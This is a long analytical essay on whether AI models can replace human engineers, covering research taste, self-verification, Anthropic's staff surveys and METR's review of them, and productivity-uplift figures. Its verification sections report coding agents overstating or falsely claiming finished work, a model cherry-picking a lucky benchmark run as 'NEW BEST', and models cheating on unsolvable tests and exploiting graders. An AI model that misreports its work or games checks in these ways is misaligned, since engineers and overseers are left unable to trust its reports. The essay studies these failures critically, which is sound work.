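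*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates research ideas without relying on a judge's opinion of each one. It gives a model only the literature up to 2025, asks for research proposals, and measures how closely these match what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models matched the broad directions of the field but fell well short on concrete approaches. The method is clever, but it measures agreement with other researchers, so it would penalize a brilliant idea that nobody else had and reward a fashionable mistake.

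None of these tests measures whether a model asks for clarification when it needs to, which GitLab expects even of intermediate engineers. An evaluator could test this by withholding one fact that changes the right solution and revealing it only if the agent asks. The score would need to penalise unnecessary questions, because an agent that asks about everything gives the work back to the engineer. The evidence on how well models handle organisational priorities is no better. It consists mainly of opinions from staff, who named organisational priorities as one of Mythos Preview's weaknesses in Anthropic's survey.

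### Is the gap likely to last?

Anthropic suggests that models may lack research taste for a while and then acquire it, as happened with explaining jokes. Its figures support this, since the success rate on open-ended tasks and the quality of Claude's next steps both rose within months. TasteVal also supports it, at least for choosing experiments.

Some of the remaining gap may come from missing context. A model can't be expected to know a company's priorities if it hasn't been told what the managers want, and new employees take months to learn them. Access to plans, messages and records of earlier decisions would probably help. But missing context can't explain the rejected papers, because those agents had received harsh reviews and had budget left, and still didn't change their approach.

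Better tools haven't solved the problem either. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after some trial runs, and it made sweeping changes based on a single run without fixing the main faults. More reasoning improved the agents' reading and writing, but the same failures remained. Several Anthropic employees worked for months on related flaws in the company's models, such as strange choices that no human researcher would make, and Anthropic didn't expect persistent feedback or better prompting to fix them.

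Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. This works best when a program can score each attempt within minutes or hours. But a company may need a year to find out whether it chose the right project, and it never sees how the alternatives would have gone. If models need feedback on such choices to acquire judgement, the gap could last much longer than recent trends suggest. Anthropic also accepts that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

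A reliable AI reviewer might be a way round this, since developers could train models to satisfy it. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations found many of the right faults, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognise good research or reject nearly everything.

I think the case that models are closing the gap with human engineers is fairly strong when someone has already chosen the problem. On choosing problems, there are only a few separate results and no series of measurements that would show a trend.

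How much this matters depends on whether the claim is that models can speed up research or that they can replace engineers. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that setting the direction takes only a single-digit percentage of the work. If setting the direction takes 5% and AI does the rest instantly, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of as much as twenty times, ignoring the wait for experiments. Models could therefore speed up research enormously without good taste, but they could not replace a staff engineer, whose main job is to decide which problems the team should solve.

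## Can models check their own work?

Models can often find their own mistakes when told to look, but they are much less reliable at checking their work before they report that it is done. Anthropic's staff named verification (checking that a claim, result or piece of code is right before relying on it) among Claude Mythos Preview's weaknesses compared with an entry-level engineer. In a sample of real coding sessions from early 2026, more than a third of the agents' reports contained a false or unsupported claim about the work.

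### What an engineer checks

An engineer fixing the online shop's slow page checks the assumption that the delay comes from the database and not, say, from oversized images. They time the page several times before and after adding the database index, because one measurement may be a fluke. Building the index may take an hour, so they check that it has finished before telling anyone it has. Finally, they place an order and see whether it appears on the page.

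A benchmark does much of the checking for the model, because its tests run whether or not the model tests its own work. If the benchmark grades only the code, a model that fails and reports the failure gets the same score as one that fails and reports success. An employer would much prefer the accurate report, because the false one leads everyone to believe an unfinished job is finished.

### Three cases from Claude Mythos Preview

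Anthropic's system card describes three sessions in which the model fell short of the company's own researchers and engineers.

In the first session, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics chips to a different type of chip. The model wrote a long document with interactive figures, but its central argument was irrelevant because the model had read the code without checking which method production systems used. The user asked twice for fact-checking and still found errors. A "triple-check" found four more, including a function that the model had invented and a diagram with its stages in the wrong order. The false report of a finished training run, mentioned earlier, came from the same session. The model could usually reach the right answer once the user questioned a claim, but it hadn't verified its claims before writing them down.

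The second case concerns Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs send messages to Claude. A user was simplifying software that added a placeholder reply after certain messages, and asked whether the API would reject two user messages in a row. The model said the API would accept them, and elaborately explained why the placeholder was there. It then reversed itself and said the API would reject them, quoting outdated documentation from memory. The model could have settled the question at the start with one call, but it ran the test only when the user asked. It sent two user messages in a row, and the API accepted them.

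In the third case, the user asked the model to make some code faster. After optimising it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, to try to get a lucky timing. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". This failure differs from the other two because the model knew the code hadn't changed and had written "lucky measurement" in its notes.

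To find these cases, Anthropic had Claude search internal complaints about Claude for examples that were typical of broader problems and easy to share. Claude also wrote the summaries, and people checked the summaries. The cases come from several versions of the model. They show how the model fails, but because they come from complaints, they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

### Why the best of 160 runs is not an improvement

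Timings vary even when the code stays the same, because the computer is also doing other things. The record of 7.473 microseconds was about two standard deviations below the median. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single run has a 2.3% chance of being at least that fast by luck. The chance that at least one of n runs will be is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

| Runs of identical code | Chance of at least one "record" this good |
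|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 160 | 97% |

With 160 runs, such a result was to be expected. The "record" is 1.4% faster than the median, and a user who believed it would expect a speedup that disappears the next time the code runs.

Engineers sometimes report the fastest of many runs, since interruptions can slow code down but never speed it up. This is fair if they run the old and new versions equally often and compare the fastest run of each. Comparing the old version's typical time with the new version's fastest time will almost always show an improvement, even when the two versions are identical.

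### How often agents' reports are wrong

The best figures from ordinary work come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared each claim in 435 reports with the record of what the agent had done. The reports came from logs that developers had agreed to share. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence, and 100 (23%) contained two or more.

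To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another announced a fix after a plugin passed a test against a stand-in for the real service, but the plugin froze as soon as the user tried it. Such false claims are easy to believe because they often came with real edits and passing tests.

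In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. The agent had reported something inaccurately in 22.6% of these episodes and written faulty code in 17.8%. The share involving inaccurate reports grew over time, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common. The figures also leave out any inaccurate report that the developer believed.

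Both studies used data that ended in April 2026. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer models under controlled conditions. It gave them five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to read every file. All the files fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

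Even by that lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the skipped files. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | Misleading reports, as a share of all runs |
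|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |

GPT-5.6 Sol covered every file slightly more often than Claude Opus 5, but when it missed some, it almost never disclosed the gap. Thoroughness and honest reporting are evidently separate, so a more capable model won't necessarily have both.

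The false reports also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. When an agent had read all the lines that revealed a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time. Most of the extra misses therefore happened because agents hadn't read the relevant lines, which a truthful report would have shown.

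These rates shouldn't be applied to all agent work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which gives a dishonesty rate of 4.6% for code summaries, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on the review jobs, Fable 5 misled the user in 40% of its runs.

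Models' admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the record contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run.

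These studies show that an employer can't take a model's report on its own work as proof. They don't show that models are worse than a junior engineer at reporting on their work, because none of the studies gave the same work to people. Engineers skim files too, and some say "done" too early. The figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026.

### How training can produce false reports

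If the score used in reinforcement learning measures a task's purpose imperfectly, training can raise the score without serving the purpose. On easy tasks this problem stays hidden, because doing the work is the simplest way to appear to have done it. Smyth and colleagues point out that long or difficult tasks take more effort to do, while claiming to have done them still takes little.

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a finished task, 0.3 for an honest report of partial work, and 0 for a false claim that it detects. If it detects 60% of false claims, then:

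average score of a false claim = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

The false claim scores higher than the honest report, so training will favour it. A developer can correct this with a better grader, a higher score for honest reports or a penalty for detected false claims. If the grader detected 80% of false claims, they would score 0.2 on average, less than the honest report.

Yang and colleagues cite an example of the same problem, in which developers trained a model to predict a computer's output in response to an agent's commands. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

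Software can also pass every technical check without doing what was asked. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) had an agent carry out tasks in business software. One task was to schedule days off under a policy that required them to be consecutive. The agent ignored the policy and reported success. Its code had run without errors, and it evidently took that to mean the task was done.

Models sometimes exploit the checker more directly, as in METR's time-horizon runs. Anthropic also gives its models coding problems that they can't solve honestly. According to *Section 4a*, a digest of the Mythos Preview system card, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% without those instructions and 37.5% with them.

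Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training causes false reports. Models may also have always done the work they reported in training, and so never learned that the report had to be true. OpenAI, however, has blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. GPT-5.6, released later, still gave misleading reports in 94% of its incomplete reviews, so a narrow correction evidently doesn't spread to every kind of work.

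### What checking costs

Suppose an agent saves an engineer four hours when its result is right, but one result in five is wrong. The engineer can find out whether a result is right by spending an hour checking it. A wrong result saves no time, because the engineer still has to do the work.

gain per task with the check = 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2 hours

Without the check, the engineer keeps that hour but discovers the errors later:

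gain per task without the check = 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × D = 3.2 − 0.2D hours

Here D is the extra cost of a late discovery, such as tracing the fault and repairing whatever it damaged.

| Extra cost of an undetected error (D) | Gain without the check | Gain with the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 16 hours | 0 | 2.2 hours |
| 40 hours | −4.8 hours | 2.2 hours |

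The check is worthwhile if an undetected error would take more than five hours to deal with. For a throwaway script, the engineer should probably skip it. For the page that hides customers' new orders, a week of complaints and repairs would cancel out the time saved on many successful tasks.

More generally, a check pays for itself when:

e × c × D > k

where e is the share of results that are wrong, c is the share of errors the check catches, and k is the time it takes. If only one result in a hundred is wrong, an hour's check is worthwhile only when an undetected error costs more than 100 hours. Better models therefore give engineers good reason to check less, and the errors that remain are more likely to go unnoticed.

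Many errors are quick to sort out. In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, resolving a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, with a median time of under six minutes. But these figures leave out the time the user spent reading and thinking, and they cover only errors that somebody noticed and challenged.

Engineers would spend less time checking if agents reported honestly on their work. If the agent marked a quarter of its results as doubtful and all the wrong ones were among them, the engineer could check only those. The average checking time would fall from an hour to 15 minutes per task, and the gain would rise from 2.2 hours to 2.95. That saving is lost if the agent reports unfinished or incorrect work as done, because the engineer can't tell which results need attention.

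### Can other agents and tests do the checking?

One reply is that a model doesn't need to check itself, because a company can have another agent review its work and run automatic tests. There is good evidence that another agent can do the review. Yang and colleagues built a checking agent on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to find such claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. A company could run a check like this on every report for very little money.

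If a reviewing agent caught 87% of wrong results and took none of the engineer's time, the average gain in the earlier example would be 3.2 − 0.2 × 0.13 × D. At a D of 40 hours, that is about 2.2 hours, the same as with a perfect check by the engineer. But the real detector finds claims that go beyond the record, which is easier than finding faults in the code. If an agent accurately reports that its tests passed, but the tests missed a bug, the detector would not flag the report.

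A reviewer may also share the first agent's mistakes. Suppose it normally misses 13% of errors, but half of all errors come from a false belief that both agents hold, and it misses all of those. Then wrong results get past it in this share of tasks:

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.13) ≈ 11%

If its errors were independent, the figure would be 2.6%. In the API case, another copy of Mythos Preview might well have approved the wrong answer because it had learned the same outdated documentation. Sending two real messages would check the answer without relying on memory.

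Adding more agents doesn't guarantee an honest report. In one experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The models covered every file more often, but when a gap remained, they still failed to disclose it in 83–100% of runs. However, nobody had told the helper agents to audit the final report. The agents behind the rejected papers in the last section showed a different weakness. They received accurate criticism but mostly responded by adding caveats.

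Extra self-checking can also be a waste. In July 2026, Anthropic listed unproductive self-verification among Claude Opus 5's limitations in biology work, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. A check is useful only if it could reveal the mistake. If production systems use a different method from the one in a tutorial, a model can find that out by looking at a production system but not by rereading the tutorial.

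Tests have the same limit, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected about half of the patches that had passed. If the agent writes the tests, it may leave out the same case it forgot in the code. Yang and colleagues describe a database change that was supposed to restore certain indexes in every table. Two tests passed and the agent reported that everything was complete, but for one type of table, which neither test covered, the code stopped before it reached the indexes.

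Newer models may need less checking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a job much like the shop's slow page, in which models were asked to cut load times across a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40, while Opus 5 achieved smaller gains and changed how the app behaved. If one result in 40 were wrong in an employer's own work, spending an hour checking each result would save time only if an undetected error wasted more than 40 hours. But this is one task, chosen and graded by the company that sells the model, and somebody still had to check the app to find that Opus 5 had changed its behaviour.

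An employer also has to know the error rate before deciding how much to check. Colleagues usually review a new engineer's work closely at first, then less closely as they learn where that person makes mistakes. What a team learns about one model may not apply to the next version. For example, a team that had learned to trust GPT-6 Astra's reports would have had to start checking again with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely to leave out known obstacles.

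## What does a staff survey show about whether a model could replace a colleague?

People who work with a model every day usually know the most about where it goes wrong. Since May 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly asked some of its technical staff whether its newest model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, and most have said no. Their comments are good evidence about what the models do badly, but the counts of yes and no answers are much weaker evidence about how close a model is to replacing anyone. The groups were small, and in the survey that mattered most, someone who saw a 40% chance of replacement would have counted as a no.

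### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic had four researchers each spend more than two hours trying Claude Opus 4 on their own work, then asked them directly whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher's job. All four said no. Seven researchers who had used early versions of the next model Anthropic surveyed staff about gave the same answer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

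Anthropic decided in advance that the first survey would count as ruling out the threshold if fewer than half the respondents thought the model could do the job and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. It kept this rule for Claude Opus 4.5, when the survey had 18 respondents. The rule was lenient, because the verdict could have been the same even if eight of the 18 had said the model could replace a junior colleague. None did, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats.

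The survey became much more important with Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests. Anthropic wrote that its decision rested primarily on the survey, but this time it set no pass mark. It said only that it would expect a model at the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of the company's research areas. Anthropic also changed the question, now asking whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would be more than 50% likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) employee.

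| Model | Who answered | Answers on replacing an entry-level researcher | Part in Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 researchers | 0 said yes | One of several tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 researchers | 0 said yes | One of several tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 0 said yes | Supported a verdict that benchmarks no longer settled |
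| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 staff, not only heavy users | 2 said already possible, 3 likely within three months; 0 after follow-up, by Anthropic's count | Main evidence |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 staff | 1 said already possible, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months; no follow-up | Secondary to experience of daily use |

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi criticized Anthropic at the time for going ahead based on a survey of its own employees once its tests stopped working, although he thought every other company's system was worse.

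The first answers for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are similar. Five of 16 respondents (31%) thought that Opus 4.6 could already replace an L4 or probably would within three months. For Mythos Preview, five of 18 (28%) gave it at least an even chance. Yet Mythos Preview was far stronger on Anthropic's research tasks, so the survey results barely reflected a large jump in ability. Respondents may have become stricter once they understood what Anthropic meant by a replacement, or the second group may have been more sceptical.

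Anthropic later ran an extended survey about Mythos Preview and published it with Claude Opus 4.7. Thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that most respondents still didn't expect the model to fully replace an L4, but were close to 50/50 on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks. Asking about parts of the job separately is an improvement, because respondents can report progress on one part without claiming that the model can do everything.

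Anthropic can judge a less capable model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. In its model report of 2 October, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was below the threshold because it was no more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had already been judged below it. This saves work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

### How five became none

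Some of the five respondents who gave Opus 4.6 a chance had contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the model could replace an L4 but would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

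That was not quite right. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true. But as METR pointed out, the accurate result is fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report.

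Anthropic had good reason to question answers that didn't fit together. The trouble is that it didn't question the eleven people who had said "unlikely". Suppose three of the 16 really believe that the model could replace an L4, and everyone has a one-in-five chance of misreading the question and giving the wrong answer. The expected number of yes answers is:

3 × 0.8 + 13 × 0.2 = 2.4 + 2.6 = 5

More than half of those five yes answers are mistakes, so following them up is worthwhile. If the conversations correct every mistake, 2.4 yes answers remain. But an average of 0.6 believers wrongly answered no, and nobody follows up with them, so the final count is a fifth too low. Anthropic could have avoided this by contacting everyone, or by adding a few randomly chosen people from the eleven who answered no.

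A follow-up conversation can also change an answer that was not a mistake. METR notes that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic skipped the follow-up for Mythos Preview but said it suspected that clarifying the answers with staff would again have lowered the numbers. Publishing the raw answers was the better choice, because readers can allow for that possible drop themselves.

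### METR's other objections

METR's most serious complaint about the form itself was that its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who thought replacement was impossible had to tick the same box as those who put the chance just below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance calls for very different safety precautions than a 1% chance.

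The wording also hinted at the expected answer. The title named ASL-4, the stronger safeguards linked to the threshold, and staff read in the opening lines that the survey was a main input to the decision about ASL-4. The label on the most important table referred to capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor and didn't object to Anthropic telling staff what the survey was for.

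The label could still matter. If the owner of the online shop asks her engineers what a junior would do that the agent can't, they will list its failures. If she instead asks which of last month's junior assignments the agent could have done, they may find that it could have done most of them. Both questions are fair, but an engineer who has just listed failures will probably give a lower estimate of what the agent can do.

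In the survey, staff judged what "modest" improvements to the scaffold would achieve, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it described the result in the Risk Report. A respondent might doubt that small changes would be enough and still expect a large engineering effort to succeed. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that some respondents thought the model would already meet the threshold if it had powerful enough scaffolding and tools.

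METR also doubted that respondents could estimate such things accurately, based on its own experiments on how AI affects developers' productivity. It especially doubted estimates of how much more people could get out of a model that the respondents had hardly used. METR listed the sample size of 16 as a further, minor weakness.

Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. The first is that a model might speed up research enormously without being able to replace any researcher, a possibility that Anthropic's current threshold covers better than the old one did. The second concerns the Risk Report's use of AI research as an early warning for automated research in all other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably reasonable, but wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, for example, weapons research.

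### Why METR agreed anyway

METR nevertheless accepted the Risk Report's conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone, but it relied on other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any of the dangerous fields. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, along with figures on its use inside the company, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

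Months of uneventful public use are a weak defence of the survey, because Anthropic needed an answer before it released Opus 4.6. A company can't count on that kind of evidence for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The verdict on Opus 4.6 was probably right, but the survey gave little assurance of that when Anthropic made the decision.

METR was not fully independent here, because the terms of this pilot let Anthropic veto publication of the review. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. But Anthropic removed nothing, and METR doesn't seem to have held back, since it called the company's main evidence inadequate.

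### How many other employees might have said yes?

Even with perfect questions, a small sample leaves a lot of room for other views. Suppose a share p of all the technical staff think that the model could replace an L4, and Anthropic picks n of them at random. The chance that none of the n holds this view is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

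p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 16 people, p is about 21%. So even if a fifth of the staff had disagreed with the reported result, a random sample of 16 could have missed them all. For one yes out of 18, the upper limit comes from adding the chance of exactly one yes to the chance of none:

(1 − p)¹⁸ + 18p(1 − p)¹⁷ = 0.025

This gives a p of about 27%. The table applies the same method to the other results.

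| Result | Share of all staff consistent with it (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 (Opus 4) | 0–60% |
| 0 of 7 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0–41% |
| 0 of 18 (Opus 4.5) | 0–19% |
| 5 of 16 (Opus 4.6, before follow-up) | 11–59% |
| 0 of 16 (Opus 4.6, after follow-up) | 0–21% |
| 1 of 18 (Mythos Preview, already a replacement) | 0.1–27% |
| 5 of 18 (Mythos Preview, already or a 50% chance within three months) | 10–53% |

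Anthropic would have needed 72 randomly chosen respondents, with none answering yes, to conclude that fewer than 5% of its staff held the view. It would have needed 368 to conclude that fewer than 1% did.

None of these samples was random, however, so the true uncertainty is larger. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic mostly asked the staff who used the model most. They know it best, but they may use it so much because their work is unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. That group was more representative, but some of its members may not have known the model well enough to judge it. Selection could raise or lower the count, and a larger sample chosen the same way would have the same problem.

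### Why a count of opinions is not a probability

The 0–21% interval is for the share of employees who think the model could replace an L4, not for the probability that it could. Most or even all of the employees could be wrong.

What the answers tell us about the model depends on how staff would have answered if it could do the job, and how they would have answered if it couldn't. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

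odds after the survey = odds before × (chance of these answers if it can / chance of these answers if it can't)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model can do the job, and that each employee would say yes 50% of the time if it can and 10% of the time if it can't. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If 16 employees judge independently and all say no, the chance falls from 20% to about one in 49,000. If five of them say yes, it rises to 55%. The conclusion depends heavily on whether we believe the first answers or the corrected ones, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the company do the follow-up.

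The figure of one in 49,000 is also far too low, because it assumes that colleagues judge independently. They use the same model with the same tools, read the same internal discussions and have the same idea of what an L4 does. If they all underestimate what a better scaffold would achieve, asking more of them won't reveal the error. If 16 noes carry only as much information as two independent ones, they reduce the chance from 20% to about 7%.

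Some respondents may also have disagreed because they were judging different jobs. Anthropic asked the Opus 4.6 respondents about an L4 in their own area. An engineer who works on routine maintenance might truthfully say yes, while a colleague who designs new training methods truthfully says no. One yes in 18 could then mean that the model can already do one kind of entry-level job. Averaging the answers or treating the yes as a mistake would hide this.

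### What staff know that tests miss

People who work with a model know how much help it needed on a task, while a benchmark would record only whether it succeeded. Several respondents said that Opus 4.6 had the "raw power" for an L4's work and sometimes finished a week-long L4 task in less than a day, with some hand-holding. They would know whether that meant two short hints or an afternoon of corrections, and which tasks they never gave the model because they expected it to fail.

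Staff described similar weaknesses in each model. They said Opus 4.5 did well on clearly specified tasks but, unlike human employees, had little grasp of the overall goal. Opus 4.6 overlooked simple solutions, missed effects of its changes that tests didn't cover, stuck to plans after new information undermined them, and lost track of context in large codebases. Besides Mythos Preview's trouble with ambiguous week-long tasks, organisational priorities and verification, staff named weaknesses in taste, following instructions and epistemics (judging how strongly the evidence supports a belief).

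These comments are more convincing than the yes-or-no counts because other evidence supports them. In Kirgis and colleagues' work, the agents whose papers reviewers rejected also kept following early plans after bad results, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests. Respondents can also describe a failure they saw last week without having to imagine what three months of engineering might achieve.

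### Which way might staff be biased?

Employees have several possible reasons to say no too readily. A yes could bring extra safety work and delay a release they want. They may not like to think that a model could do a colleague's job, or could have done their own a few years ago. People tend to remember a model's strangest mistakes. They may also compare it with an L4 who has had a year to learn how the company works, rather than one in their first week. Some will still use a new model in the way that suited the last one, and never find out what it can do.

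Other biases would make staff more likely to answer yes. People who join an AI company often expect rapid progress, and those who own shares gain if its products seem powerful. An engineer who keeps correcting an agent may give it full credit for the finished work. Someone worried about safety might answer yes because a yes would lead to stronger precautions.

There is no good estimate of how these biases balance out, and the balance may change. A careless yes has no consequences for the company while a threshold is far away. Once a release depends on the survey, everyone involved knows it, so the pressure on their answers is greatest when the company most needs the survey.

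### What would a better survey ask?

METR recommends surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either letting respondents give any percentage or adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also wants Anthropic to report what access each respondent had to the model and for how long. These changes are easy to make, and they would fix the survey's worst fault, which is that a single answer option covers everything from 0% to 50%.

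The questions could also be much more concrete. "Drop-in replacement" combines dozens of skills with a guess about future tools, and few people can have a clear picture of all that. For a recent L4 assignment that the respondent knows well, a survey could ask:

- What is the chance that the model would have finished it to the same standard, with the scaffold you use now?
- How many hours of your time would the model have needed, and how many did the L4 need?
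- What would most probably have gone wrong?
- What is the chance that another new L4 would have finished it?

The last question provides a human baseline. If staff give the model a 40% chance and a new L4 a 95% chance, the gap is large. If they give the L4 only 50%, they are holding the model to a standard that many new employees wouldn't meet.

Answers about real assignments can also be checked. After the survey, Anthropic could give the model some of the assignments and compare the results with the forecasts. A standard measure is the Brier score:

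score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a lower score is better. An employee who gave a 10% chance to a task that the model then completed would score 0.81, while one who gave it 60% would score 0.16. Comparing forecasts with outcomes over many tasks would show whose judgement to trust, and whether staff as a group expect too little or too much of the models.

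Nobody can properly score a forecast of what three months of scaffold work would achieve unless somebody does the work, but forecasts in the Opus 4.6 survey did get a partial test. Three respondents said in February that the model would probably become a drop-in replacement within three months. In April, Anthropic concluded that even the stronger Mythos Preview was not one, so the three were probably too optimistic or had a lower standard in mind. The test is only partial because Anthropic's conclusion was itself a judgement based on what its staff had seen.

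Ideally, an outside organisation would run the survey, keep the answers anonymous and ask everyone the same follow-up questions. Asking the same people about each new model would also make it easier to tell a real improvement from a change in who answered. The survey would take little staff time. If 72 employees spent two hours each, as the first respondents did in May 2025, the total would be 144 hours, less than a month of one engineer's time.

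## What does it mean to say that AI makes engineers four times as productive?

The statement can mean that engineers finish their current tasks four times as fast, or that their work has become four times as valuable. Engineers can work four times as fast without their work becoming nearly that much more valuable. The figure comes from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reports how much technical staff thought the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI. Their estimates varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. In the same passage, Anthropic put the effect on its overall pace of AI progress below 2x.

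Both figures could be right, depending on what the staff meant by productivity and on how much faster AI improves when the people building it get more done.

### One working week, several answers

Suppose an engineer at the online shop works 40 hours a week. Without AI, she would spend 16 of them on coding and 24 on meetings, design and review. An agent makes the coding five times faster, so it now takes 3.2 hours, and the speed-up for the whole week's work is:

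40 / (24 + 16/5) = 40 / 27.2 ≈ 1.5

She still works 40 hours, which leaves her 12.8 hours to fill. She spends them on things she would never have built by hand, such as a live map of orders and a dashboard that charts the speed of every page. The agent makes this work ten times faster, so she produces what would have taken her 128 hours. If someone asks how much longer this week's tasks would have taken without AI, the true answer is:

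speed uplift = (40 + 128) / 40 = 4.2

The map and the dashboard aren't worth much to the shop, though. If an hour's worth of them is a fifth as valuable as an hour's worth of her usual work, the 128 hours count as 25.6:

value uplift = (40 + 25.6) / 40 ≈ 1.6

She could therefore honestly report "about 4x" in a week when her work was worth 1.6 times as much as before. The table lists other things "4x" might mean.

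| Quantity | Question it answers | The engineer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on old tasks | How much faster does AI make the work she did before she had it? | 1.5 |
| Speed uplift on new tasks | How much longer would this week's tasks have taken without AI? | 4.2 |
| Value uplift | How many times more valuable is her week's work? | 1.6 |
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would staff without AI have to do everything to match what they achieve with it? | About 1.6 |
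| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff without AI would match it? | More than 1.6 |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the work, measured in hours without AI, did the agent do? | 86% |

METR (2026) calls jobs like the order map "Cadillac tasks", meaning low-value work that people do only because AI has made it cheap. METR also shows that the first three quantities normally come in a fixed order:

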